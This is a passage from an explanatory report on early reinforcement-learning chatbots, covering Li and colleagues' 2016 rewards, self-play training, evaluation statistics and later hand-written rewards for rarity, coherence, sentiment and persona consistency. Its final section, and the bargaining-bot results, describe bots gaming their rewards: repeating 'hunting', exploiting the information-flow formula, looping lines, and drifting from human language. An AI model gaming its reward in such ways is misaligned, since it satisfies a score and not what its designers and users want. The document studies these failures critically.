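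Researchers can estimate a separate reward for each word, but this takes a lot of computation. In 2017 Li and colleagues took each partial reply, let the bot finish it five times and averaged the scores of the results. A 20-word reply needs 100 complete samples. One batch of 128 examples took about a minute on a single graphics processor, so they spread the work over eight. A similar method in the image-captioning work on SPIDEr reportedly made training faster and more stable than one shared reward did. These methods divide the credit within a single reply, but they don't determine which turn of a conversation deserves it.

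### Too many possible replies

The bot also has far more actions to choose from than is usual in reinforcement learning. Saleh and colleagues' bot had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, so it had 20,000 possible actions at each step, compared with tens in an Atari game.

The bot samples only five candidates per turn, a tiny part of the possible replies, and the reward has no effect on a reply that is never sampled. If a very good reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bot will produce it about once in every 200 visits to the same state, and with 0.8 million openers it probably won't return to the same one that often. The network can generalise from similar replies to other messages, but this kind of training probably works mainly by shifting probability among replies that the bot already gives fairly often. Some later researchers reduced the number of choices by rewarding decisions about whole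 replies instead of words.

### A partner with the same faults

In the third stage, the bot conversed only with a copy of itself. A person might object to an irrelevant question, notice a contradiction or leave. The copy was unlikely to do so reliably, because it had learned from the same subtitles as the bot and tended to answer the same way. The forward and backward networks that computed much of the reward had also learned from those subtitles. If all of them missed the same kind of mistake, nothing in the training would correct it.

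If both speakers keep learning, they can also drift together into habits that work only between themselves. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. When they updated both bots, the bots' language moved away from human language, so they updated only one and kept its partner fixed. Saleh and colleagues also used a fixed copy, and limited each conversation to seven utterances because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off topic. Li and colleagues described one policy for both speakers and didn't mention a fixed partner.

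Keeping the partner fixed doesn't remove the faults it shares with the bot being trained. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game scores each side out of 10, or zero if they fail to agree, so it shows clearly how practice against a copy carries over to people.

| Bot | Against the fixed bot | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.4 (partner 5.5) | 4.7 (partner 5.8) |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.1 (partner 4.2) | 4.3 (partner 5.0) |

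After training, the bot scored 1.7 more points against its practice partner but 0.4 fewer against people. Its deals with people were slightly better, averaging 6.4 points instead of 6.2, but it reached a deal in only 67.3% of conversations, down from 76.5%. Unlike bargaining, chit-chat has no winner, so the gap may not be the same size for a chatbot. But a chatbot could have the same problem if it learns to get good answers from a copy that is easier to talk to than a person.

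## What did the first experiments show?

Li and colleagues tested three bots on film dialogue: the plain sequence-to-sequence model, the same kind of model with mutual information re-ranking, and the bot trained by reinforcement learning (the RL bot). A program measured how long each bot could keep talking to a copy of itself and how varied its replies were. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, then compared the RL bot's output with the re-ranking bot's.

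The re-ranked bot was a stronger baseline than the plain model, but it wasn't the network from the second training stage, so any difference between it and the RL bot combines the effects of the second and third stages. Li and colleagues reported no test that left out one stage or one of the three rewards.

These are the results that needed no judges:

| | Plain model | Re-ranked | RL bot |
|---|---|---|---|
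| Average turns before the conversation failed | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| distinct-1 | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| distinct-2 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

### Longer conversations between copies

For the length test, Li and colleagues took 1,000 opening messages and had two copies of each bot continue the conversation. A conversation ended when one copy gave a dull reply, or when a speaker's turn shared more than 80% of its words with that speaker's previous turn. The program detected dull replies by matching them against a list of eight phrases. Li and colleagues admitted that this method could miss some dull replies and flag others that weren't dull. They kept every conversation under eight turns.

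The printed conversations show how the rule works. The re-ranked bots' exchange about the restroom ends at turn 5, when the first speaker says "See you later" for the second time. The second speaker's "See you later" at turn 4 doesn't end it, because the rule compares each speaker's turns only with that speaker's own earlier turns. From the same opening question, the RL bots get to turn 7 before one of them says "I don't know what you are talking about". In another pair of conversations, which opens with "How old are you?", that phrase comes at turn 4 for the re-ranked bots and turn 5 for the RL bots. In both pairs, training delayed the dull reply but didn't prevent it.

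This measure is a problem because it is very close to what the training rewarded. The ease-of-answering score also relied on a list of eight dull phrases, and the information flow score also penalized a turn that resembled the same speaker's previous one. Neither the plain model nor the re-ranked bot had been trained to avoid these endings. Li and colleagues didn't say whether the two lists were the same, and the code Li later published covers six papers on dialogue but not this one.

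The result still carries some information, because the bot could have earned a higher reward without its conversations lasting any longer. The reward used a fixed network's estimate of what would come next, while the test used what the copies actually wrote. The conversations lasted about one turn longer, so the training achieved roughly what its designers had asked for. That is much weaker than showing that the conversations were better. Two copies can also repeat a loop of several different lines without triggering the rule, and Li and colleagues found such loops in their error analysis. *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (2018) reused the length measure but also had people chat with the bots.

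### Variety and overlap with human replies

The RL bot used about 17 different words for every 1,000 words it wrote, compared with 11 for the re-ranked bot and 6 for the plain model. This measure of variety is more independent of the reward than conversation length is, because none of the reward's three scores compares a reply with the bot's replies to other messages. It isn't fully independent, because the coherence score is higher for replies that are specific to one message.

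The gain is also not very large compared with the group's earlier results. In their 2015 film test, Li and colleagues got a slightly higher distinct-1 and a much higher distinct-2 without reinforcement learning, just by penalising common replies during the search. This is only a rough comparison, because the test messages were different and both ratios tend to fall as a bot writes more text. But if variety were the only goal, the extra training would be hard to justify.

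BLEU measures something else, the overlap between a bot's reply and the reply a person gave. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, described it as a cheap substitute for human judges of translations. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, a program works out what share of the bot's sequences also occur in the human text. With P₁ to P₄ for these shares, the usual formula is

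BLEU = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

where b is a penalty for output shorter than the human text. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

Suppose a person replied "I thought you were twelve" and the bot wrote "I thought you were older". Four of the bot's five words match, as do three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences. The two replies are equally long, so b is 1 and the score is 67. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before computing the shares. Scores between 1 and 1.5 mean the bots' replies shared very little wording with the human ones.

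This matters less than it would for a translation system. Papineni reported correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between BLEU and human judgments of translations. For chat, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, asked volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with several automatic scores. On Twitter conversations, the rank correlation between the ratings and the four-word version of BLEU was 0.34, while the ratings from two halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.95. In one of their examples, someone suggests seeing a movie. A bot that agrees and mentions a film about Turing would score 0 because the person in the data declined, using different words.

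Li and colleagues therefore left BLEU out of their main results and reported it in a footnote, based on 2,500 message-reply pairs with one human reply each. They wrote that the RL bot did worse on BLEU, as they expected, because its training no longer aimed at predicting human replies. The printed figures only partly support this, placing the RL bot below the re-ranked bot but above the plain model. The 2015 film test had given 1.28 to the plain model and 1.44 to the re-ranked one, so the 2016 footnote may have swapped the figures for the plain model and the RL bot, though the match may also be a coincidence. The discrepancy matters little because BLEU tracks chat quality so weakly.

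### What the judges preferred

All three parts of the human evaluation compared the RL bot with the re-ranked bot. Three judges assessed each item and could call a tie.

| Question | Items | RL bot won | RL bot lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 500 replies | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to? | 500 replies | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 200 conversations | 72% | 12% | 16% |

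The RL bot's single replies were about as good as the re-ranked bot's but easier to answer, and its conversations with itself were much better.

A random sample of nine replies from each bot helps explain the gap between the first two rows. When asked for its full name, the re-ranked bot wrote "I have no idea" and the RL bot wrote "What's yours?" The RL bot's reply is easier to respond to, but neither answers the question. Four of the RL bot's nine replies end in a question, compared with one of the re-ranked bot's. Li and colleagues also noticed this tendency and described it as handing the conversation over to the user.

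The other differences don't all favor the same bot. When asked whether it played football, the RL bot said it loved football, while the re-ranked bot just said no. But when asked "How come you never say it?", the re-ranked bot gave a reason, saying it didn't want to hurt the other person. The RL bot said it didn't think it was a good idea, which is close to one of the stock phrases the plain model overused in 2015.

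*Teaching Machines to Converse* prints the instructions for the ease-of-answering question. Each task was meant to take about a minute, and judges received a bonus if their answers to the same task were consistent. The bonus probably discouraged careless clicking, but it also gave judges a reason to guess what the others would choose, and a question mark at the end of a reply is an obvious cue. The published results don't show how much this affected the votes, but it means that three votes on one item are not independent.

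### How much the votes prove

Li and colleagues called the second and third differences significant but reported no significance tests or confidence intervals. This was normal in the field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 human-evaluation experiments from the 2019 edition of the conference where Li and colleagues had published, and found significance tests in only 24% of them.

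The percentages are enough for a simple check, the sign test. It sets ties aside and asks how often two equally good bots would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If each of n decided items is a fair coin toss, the number of wins averages n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2. The distance from an even split, measured in standard deviations, is then

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

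Chance alone produces a z beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that each item counts once, for example by the majority vote of its three judges. Li and colleagues didn't explain how they combined the votes.

| Question | Wins | Losses | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply | 200 | 180 | 1.0 |
| Easier to respond to | 260 | 115 | 7.5 |
| Better conversation | 144 | 24 | 9.3 |

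Two equally good bots would produce a split at least as uneven as 200 to 180 about 30% of the time. The other two results are far too uneven to be explained by chance.

If the percentages were instead shares of all 1,500 individual votes, the first comparison would be 600 to 540, with a z of 1.8. That is still below the usual threshold, and it is too high because it treats the three votes on each item as independent. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, recommends that analyses also account for ties. Splitting the 120 tied items evenly between the bots lowers the item-level z slightly, to 0.9, which doesn't change the conclusion either.

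The first comparison doesn't show that the single replies were equally good. With 500 items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in the re-ranked bot's favour to about 12 in the RL bot's favour. A test would need roughly 3,700 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. Few researchers ran tests that large. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* puts the median human evaluation at 100 texts, so 500 was large by comparison.

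Li and colleagues might have learned more from the same number of votes by using more messages and fewer judges per message. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that spreading ratings over more items made the test more sensitive when models were compared by counting wins. However, those simulations compared models against human ratings and did not ask judges to choose between two replies.

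Li and colleagues saw no significant improvement in the single replies. They had not expected any, because they had trained the bot for the long-term reward rather than for the next line. In their 2017 paper, they acknowledged that the 2016 system had improved only the multi-turn conversations.

### Judges who read but did not chat

The largest result, 72% against 12%, comes from conversations in which no person took part. Judges compared conversations between two copies of the RL bot with conversations between two copies of the re-ranked bot.

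This probably made the RL bot's advantage look larger than a user would have found it. The re-ranked bot was especially bad at talking to itself, and both of its printed conversations had broken down by turn 5. A person who had said "See you later" once would be unlikely to keep saying it, so some of these loops would never start. The comparison also changed both speakers, whereas in a chat with a person only half the turns would come from the bot, and the person could restart a conversation that would have stalled between two copies.

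Five turns was also the longest conversation in the RL bot's training, and the test used the same partner. The result therefore doesn't show how the bot would do at turn 20, or with someone who changes the subject.

The ease-of-answering result is somewhat better evidence about users, because the judges had to consider how they might respond to the bot. But they only had to pick a reply, not answer it. They also saw one reply at a time, so they couldn't get tired of a bot that kept ending its turns with questions.

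Li and colleagues concluded that their bot produced more interactive replies and more sustained conversations, and called the work a first step. They also reported that the bot sometimes brought up a less relevant topic. They thought the fundamental problem was that their hand-written reward was incomplete. The following year they wrote that such rewards can lead to worse replies, and they replaced their three formulas with a network trained to tell human replies from the bot's.

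## What other rewards did researchers write?

Li and colleagues turned to a learned reward in 2017, but other groups kept writing rewards by hand until about 2021. Some rewarded rare words or replies close in meaning to the message. Others rewarded a bot for cheering up its partner or for staying consistent with a list of facts about itself.

These rewards differ mainly in what they score and how they calculate the score. A reward can score either the bot's own words or the partner's reaction to them. The score can come from a fixed formula, such as a word count, or from a neural network that researchers first trained to classify text. This report counts rewards that use a classifier as hand-written because researchers decided what the classifier should look for, and nobody had to rate the bot's replies.

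### Rare words

Li's lecture slides had listed a score for rare words that never made it into the 2016 reward. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2016) used a similar one in *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity*. Their score was inverse document frequency (IDF), which search engines use to separate informative words from common ones:

idf(w) = log (N / n_w)

N is the number of sentences in the data, and n_w is the number that contain the word w. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs in half of all sentences scores 0.7, and one that occurs in a thousandth of them scores 6.9. The reward for a reply is the average score of its words.

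The data were 141,204 conversations from a help desk for Windows and Office, not chit-chat. Dull replies are a problem there too. In one example the ordinary bot wrote "okay, thank you for that information", while the bot trained with the reward sent the customer a link to click, as the human agent had done.

The training departed from REINFORCE in an odd way. The program computed the reward on the reply w that the bot had generated, but it took the gradient on the correct reply y*, the one the human agent had given:

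∇J ≈ (idf(w) − b) ∇log p(y*|x)

REINFORCE scores a reply and then adjusts the probability of that same reply. Here the human reply becomes more probable whenever the bot's reply scores above the baseline b. Yao and colleagues set b to 1.0, and the bot's output averaged about 2.4, so most updates pushed the bot towards the human reply, as maximum-likelihood training does. In those updates, the reward only changed the size of the step. It made the step larger when the bot's reply already used rare words and smaller when the reply was dull, which seems the wrong way round.

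| Method | BLEU | Average IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.42 | 2.35 |
| Re-ranking with a backward model | 11.47 | 2.37 |
| IDF as a reward | 11.70 | 2.40 |
| Re-ranking by IDF | 11.43 | 2.83 |
| Drawing words at random | 7.02 | 2.76 |

The reward raised average IDF by only 0.05. Re-ranking an ordinary bot's replies by IDF raised it by 0.48, to slightly above the training data's 2.74. The reward gave the best BLEU score, which makes sense if it worked mainly as extra training on human replies. Yao and colleagues reported no human ratings, so it's unclear whether customers would have preferred any of these bots.

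IDF also takes no account of the message. A string of product names would score very well in reply to anything.

### Closeness to the message

A coherence reward compares the reply with the message. In 2018, Zhang, Lan and colleagues argued in *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation* that maximum-likelihood training heavily penalizes a bot for giving a low probability to something people say, but barely penalizes it for giving a high probability to something people rarely say. Correcting this would require the true probability of each reply, which nobody knows, so they used the similarity between message and reply as a substitute.

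To justify this, they had three annotators grade the replies to 300 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and computed the average cosine similarity between post and reply for each grade.

| Grade | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 1, not fluent or illogical | 0.602 |
| 2, fluent but unrelated | 0.574 |
| 3, weakly related and common | 0.603 |
| 4, strongly related | 0.621 |
| 5, strongly related and like a real person | 0.664 |

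Zhang and colleagues considered the two measures consistent, but the link looks weak. The worst replies were about as similar to the post as the middling ones. The researchers had also left out replies identical to the post, because those have a perfect similarity and would probably get a low grade. Training a bot on this score involves no such exclusion, so the bot would earn the highest possible reward by copying the post.

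They tried three kinds of coherence model. The simplest was the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of the two texts. It rewards similarity to the other speaker's message, whereas Li and colleagues' information flow score penalized similarity to the bot's own previous turn.

Another reward came from a matching network, trained in advance to score the true reply to a post above replies taken from other posts. Researchers tested two designs. One turns each text into a single list of numbers and compares the lists. The other, MatchPyramid, builds a grid of similarities between every word of the post and every word of the reply, then detects patterns in it.

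The last reward, used in dual learning, is the backward part of Li and colleagues' coherence score, log p(x|y), without the division by length. Li and colleagues kept the backward network fixed, but in dual learning it is a second chatbot. The two chatbots take turns rewarding each other, and both keep learning.

Zhang and colleagues trained on three million pairs from Weibo and three million from film subtitles. The annotators' average grades were as follows.

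| Reward | Weibo | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Cosine similarity | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| MatchPyramid | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Fixed backward network | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Whole-sentence matching | 3.21 | 3.11 |
| Dual learning | 3.30 | 3.20 |

Every bot trained with a reward beat the one trained without by a fair margin. But only one of the new rewards beat the existing method, the fixed backward network. Dual learning scored about 0.1 of a grade higher, whole-sentence matching tied, and cosine similarity and MatchPyramid did worse. If each bot's average rests on 300 posts, 0.1 is roughly one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. These numbers don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that all four of their models were significantly better than the baselines.

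One printed example suggests how the matching rewards could go wrong. To a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade, the bot with no reward replied "It is amazing", and the bot trained with MatchPyramid replied "Wade, Wade, Wade".

### The partner's next mood

Some researchers rewarded feeling instead of content, most simply by scoring the tone of the bot's own words. *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018) used a politeness classifier to reward a bot trained on film dialogue. The classifier, trained on request messages from Wikipedia, was usually right, but it gave strongly polite or rude scores to some neutral lines, such as "they were in a car accident".

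A pleasant reply can also be the wrong one. In one test conversation, a person said they had frozen when it was their turn to get on a roller coaster. A bot rewarded for positive words answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!"

That example comes from Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, who rewarded the bot for how the other person would feel after reading the reply. They built the reward in steps:

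1. They trained a classifier to label text by its sentiment. It was right about 91% of the time. Like many later classifiers, it was a version of BERT, a network that had already learned general patterns of English from a large amount of text.
2. They used this classifier to label what users said in existing conversations.
3. They trained another copy of BERT to read a user's turn and the reply to it, and to predict the sentiment of the user's next turn. It was right about 71% of the time.
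4. While the chatbot trained, this predictor scored each reply the bot sampled, and the score was the reward.

Like the 2016 ease-of-answering score, this reward estimates the next turn without generating it, so training needed no simulated conversations. Shin and colleagues mixed the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss into the training to keep the replies readable.

As a control, they trained another bot in the same way but rewarded it for the sentiment of its own reply. Three crowdworkers rated each bot's replies in 50 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5.

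| Replies from | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot with no reward | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Bot rewarded for its own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Bot rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| People | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

To the roller-coaster story, the bot with the look-ahead reward said, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared."

Fifty conversations is a small test. If ratings typically vary by about one point, the standard error of a difference between two bots is about 0.12, even if all 150 ratings are independent. The 0.15 gain in empathy over the control could therefore be chance, but the 0.41 gain in relevance probably isn't. It's a little surprising that a reward for the user's mood helped relevance most, but users are unlikely to be pleased by a reply that misreads their story.

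The 71% accuracy is hard to interpret. A person's next turn depends a lot on what has happened to them, so a predictor could often be right while making little use of the bot's reply. To that extent, it would give every reply to a sad story the same low score, and the bot would learn little from it. In *Learning to converse with empathy in open-domain dialogue systems*, Shin (2020) analysed the method's errors and proposed three improved versions. Raters significantly preferred the best of these to the other models. *CheerBots* (2021) rewarded the change in a simulated speaker's emotional state instead of the state itself.

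*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains bots that carry out tasks for a user. The bot samples several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion scored +1, 0 or −1. Each reply's reward depends on how its score compares with the others, so a user who was already annoyed doesn't lower the reward for all of them.

### Getting to know each other

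The rewards described so far score one reply at a time, but some groups, like Li and colleagues, scored whole simulated conversations. *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* rewarded length and relevance. Saleh and colleagues compared several rewards, including some that discouraged toxic and repetitive language.

In *Know More about Each Other*, Bao, He and colleagues (2019) wanted the two speakers to learn about each other. They used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers. Each worker received a persona, a short list of facts such as "i like to ski", and had to play that person while getting to know their partner.

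Their reward adds an informativeness score to a coherence score. For informativeness, a program checks by keyword which persona facts each turn mentions. The score is the share of facts mentioned by the end of the conversation, minus a penalty every time a turn repeats one. With five facts, a conversation that mentions three and repeats one scores 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.4. For coherence, a trained network rates from 0 to 1 how well each turn fits the conversation and the personas, and the program adds up the ratings.

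Bao and colleagues' bot first chose a persona fact and then wrote a reply based on it. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only the choice of fact, and left the part that wrote the sentences as it was after ordinary training. Earlier work had suggested that rewarding the writing itself could damage the language.

They compared their bot with the 2016 method, which they had rebuilt on top of a stronger bot called KG-Net. For each comparison, crowdworkers read 100 pairs of simulated eight-turn conversations. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result.

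| Comparison | Won | Lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against KG-Net without reinforcement learning | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Against KG-Net with the 2016 rewards | 79 | 12 | 9 |

The 2016 rewards appear to have made KG-Net worse. Its distinct-2 fell from 0.092 to 0.049, and it mentioned fewer persona facts. In a printed conversation, it answered a question about its job by repeating the word "chef". This is one of the few tests of the 2016 rewards by another group, though a team has less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than its own.

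The comparison can't show whether the new reward was better than the old one, because Bao and colleagues also protected the bot's writing from the reward. They thought the lack of this protection might explain the 2016 method's poor language. As in 2016, the judges also read conversations between copies of a bot rather than talking with it themselves.

### Staying in character

A bot can mention persona facts and still contradict its persona. In one conversation that Bao and colleagues printed, their own bot's persona was a single woman who wanted to be a chef, but it said it was a stay-at-home mom.

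*You Impress Me* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a trained network to score how strongly each turn relates to the speaker's persona. The network learned by telling a speaker's real persona from a random one. In a harder test with 32 personas to choose from, it found the right one 93.8% of the time, and 78.2% when the persona's facts had been reworded. A word-matching baseline was right 67.5% and 9.7% of the time.

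Their bot practised against a fixed copy of itself, and its reward counted the partner's turns as well as its own. For a turn by the bot, the persona part of the reward is

R₃ = (score of this turn) + 0.5 × (partner's next turn) + 0.25 × (bot's next turn) + …

with the weight halving at each further turn. So if the bot asks "what are your hobbies?" and the partner names a hobby from its persona, the question earns half the score of the answer. The full reward was 0.4 R₁ + 0.1 R₂ + 0.5 R₃, where R₁ is a language model's estimate of how natural the sentence is and R₂ comes from a classifier that judges whether the turn follows from the conversation.

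Ordinary training scored 18.14 on a measure of word overlap with human replies. R₁ and R₂ together raised the score to 18.41, and the persona reward raised it to 19.08. People rated 200 replies on a scale from 1 to 4 and gave the bot 2.62 on average, against 2.02 and 1.96 for two leading rivals. However, they didn't rate a version of the bot without the rewards, so some of the lead may come from the bot's other features. A reply also had to be consistent with the persona to get the top mark.

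A relevance score can miss contradictions, because "I hate hunting" is about as relevant to "I like hunting" as "I hunt every weekend" is. Two other groups therefore used entailment classifiers, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.

*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) subtracted the highest contradiction probability over all the persona facts from the highest entailment probability. *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) used averages instead of maximums and counted contradictions double. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a persona has five facts, including "i'm 40 years old".

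| Reply | Highest probabilities (Song) | Averages (Mesgar) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am 40" (entailment 0.9 for one fact) | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| "I am 50" (contradiction 0.9 for one fact) | −0.9 | −0.36 |
| A reply that restates all five facts (0.9 each) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With averages, a bot gains by packing in more facts. With the highest probabilities, one fact is enough.

Both groups added other rewards to protect the quality of the language. Song and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell human replies from the bot's, and kept training it as the bot changed. They tested each part separately, using a different entailment classifier to check the replies. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the bot predicts human replies, so lower is better.

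| Reward | Entailed by persona | Contradicts persona | Perplexity | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 12.1% | 34.5 | 0.082 |
| Naturalness only | 14.0% | 11.3% | 32.3 | 0.108 |
| Consistency only | 17.1% | 7.2% | 41.3 | 0.052 |
| Both | 19.1% | 5.6% | 29.9 | 0.128 |

The consistency reward made the bot more consistent, but by itself it also made the bot less varied and worse at predicting what people say. With both rewards, every measure improved. The classifier that checked the replies was trained on the same labelled data as the one in the reward, so the two may share some mistakes. Song and colleagues also tried to measure consistency with human judges but got no significant result, because the judges labelled most replies neutral. Five judges rated the overall quality of 100 replies per bot from 0 to 2, and the full method averaged 1.20, against 1.12 for the best rival.

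Mesgar and colleagues added three rewards to the persona score: cosine similarity to the partner's last message, a language model's score for fluency, and a penalty for repeating a word several times in a row. They chose the weights by trying about 30 combinations and keeping the one whose replies overlapped most with human replies. To measure consistency, seven people then labelled 100 replies from the bot before and after reinforcement learning.

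| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with persona | 43.7% | 52.7% |
| Contradictory | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| Average plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.50 |

Consistency improved overall. About half of the contradictory replies became consistent, but 15% of the consistent ones became contradictory.

The classifier seems to have missed many contradictions, and the reward can't discourage those it misses. It found contradictions in only 1.8% of the pairs of a reply and a persona fact. With five facts per persona, that is at most about 9% of the replies from the bot before training, half the share that the judges found. The judges also counted contradictions of earlier turns, which explains part of the gap.

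### Whose words, and what scores them

| Reward | Words it scores | What does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, Li and colleagues | Partner's, predicted | Fixed chatbot |
| Rare words, Yao and colleagues | Bot's | Word counts |
| Coherence, Zhang and colleagues | Bot's | Cosine formula, trained matcher or second chatbot |
| Look-ahead sentiment, Shin and colleagues | Partner's, predicted | Trained classifier |
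| Getting acquainted, Bao and colleagues | Both speakers', simulated | Keyword formula and trained network |
| Persona relevance, Liu and colleagues | Both speakers', simulated | Trained networks |
| Persona consistency, Song and colleagues | Bot's | Two trained classifiers |
| Persona consistency, Mesgar and colleagues | Bot's | Trained classifier, language model and two formulas |

Only Shin and colleagues compared a reward for the bot's own words with a reward for the partner's reaction while keeping the rest of the training the same. Their result favours the partner's reaction, but it comes from only 50 conversations. In all of these rewards, the partner's reaction came from a network's prediction or a copy of the bot, not from a person. Other researchers later based rewards on the reactions of real users.

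The evidence for classifiers over formulas is also fairly weak. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the trained matchers beat cosine similarity by 0.03 to 0.13 of a grade. Song and colleagues tried two entailment classifiers, one 81% accurate and the other 89%. The better one raised the share of entailed replies only from 18.7% to 19.1%. Adding the naturalness reward made more difference than improving the classifier.

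Classifiers can measure things that no simple formula captures, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, but their mistakes are harder to foresee. Anyone who reads the IDF formula can see that it would reward a string of rare words, while it's much less obvious what an entailment classifier will accept. When Mesgar and colleagues trained a bot on the persona score alone and gave it the fact "i like hunting", it answered "hi how are you doing?" with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting".

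## How did the bots game the rewards?

The bot that answered "hi how are you doing?" with "hunting hunting hunting hunting hunting" was gaming its reward, which means earning a high score by behaving in a way its designers didn't want. Li and colleagues reported nothing that blatant in 2016, but their formulas allow it. Anyone can work out from a formula which replies would score highest, but a bot learns to give those replies only if it samples similar ones during training, so a loophole in the formula may never show up in a conversation.

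### What the 2016 formulas allow

The information flow score has no upper limit and rises ever faster as the similarity between a speaker's last two turns approaches zero. A drop in similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the score. A drop from 0.11 to 0.01 adds 2.40, although most readers would presumably find the two turns unrelated at either similarity.

A bot could use these points to make up for changing the subject. Suppose the other speaker asks "How old are you?" and the bot replies "Do you like boats?" In this invented example, the reply scores 3.0 for ease of answering and −4.0 for coherence, and only its similarity to the bot's previous turn varies.

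| Similarity to previous turn | Information flow | After weighting by 0.25 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 | −1.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.58 | −0.67 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.15 | −0.10 |

In the earlier example, "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" had a total of −0.50. The question about boats is less coherent, which lowers its total by 0.70 after weighting, but it still scores higher if its similarity to the previous turn is below about 0.05. A fall in similarity from 0.5 to 0.01 offsets a loss of almost 2 points of coherence, which is about what a reply would lose if each of its words became seven times less probable.

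A real bot's gain from this loophole would depend on its encoder, and Li and colleagues didn't report the similarities their encoder produced. If unrelated sentences rarely scored below 0.5, a bot would rarely gain more than about 0.17 by changing the subject, and the loophole would hardly matter.

The ease-of-answering score goes up whenever the eight dull phrases become less probable as replies, whatever the reason. A farewell should score well because the most likely reply is another farewell, and a question with a stock answer, such as "What's your name?", should also score well. Gibberish may score worse than one might expect, since the dull phrase "I don't know what you are talking about" is a sensible reply to it.

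This score has no mathematical limit either, but it probably has a practical one. The later words of a stock phrase depend mostly on the words before them, so the bot's reply has little influence on them. In the earlier example, "I have no idea" gave a score of 0.90. If a reply cuts the probability of "I" as the next word from 0.2 to 0.001 and the probabilities of the other three words stay the same, the score rises only to 2.23, which adds 0.33 to the total reward.

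The backward part of the coherence score is highest when the reply makes the message certain, and the easiest way for a bot to achieve this is to repeat the message. For "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" the backward part was −1.4. If repeating the message raised it to zero, its maximum, the total reward would rise by 0.70. The information flow score doesn't directly discourage this, because it ignores the other speaker's message. The forward part probably does, since people rarely answer a question by repeating it word for word. If both copies of the bot repeated each other, each would soon repeat itself too, and its information flow score would fall to zero.

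### Loops, new topics and questions

The clearest failure that Li and colleagues printed is a loop about names and ages. One copy of the bot asks "What's your name?" and the other says "Daniel." The first asks "How old are you?" and the other answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The copies then keep repeating those last three lines.

When two copies of the bot take turns cycling through three lines, neither repeats one of its own lines until six turns later. The information flow score misses this repetition because it compares only a speaker's consecutive turns. Comparing turns further apart wouldn't have been enough, because the training conversations ended after five turns at most. The conversation-length test would have missed the loop too.

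Li and colleagues blamed the loop on the bot's short history. The bot based each reply on only the last two turns, so if it always gave its top-ranked reply, it would respond the same way whenever those two turns came up again and could never leave the loop.

A later stopping rule would also miss the name-and-age loop. In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, a simulated conversation ends if three turns in a row are nearly identical in meaning, or if one speaker's consecutive turns are. Under the paper's 20-turn limit, the loop could run about six times.

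It isn't clear that the reward caused the loop. Each line is easy to answer and fits the line before, so the reward did little to discourage the repetition. But copies of a chatbot talking to each other can also get stuck without this kind of training. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) describes bots trained on film dialogue that repeated "what?", "I don't know" or "I'm sorry" for several turns. Recent large language models also fall into patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, and found that each model's debates settled into a recognisable style whatever the topic.

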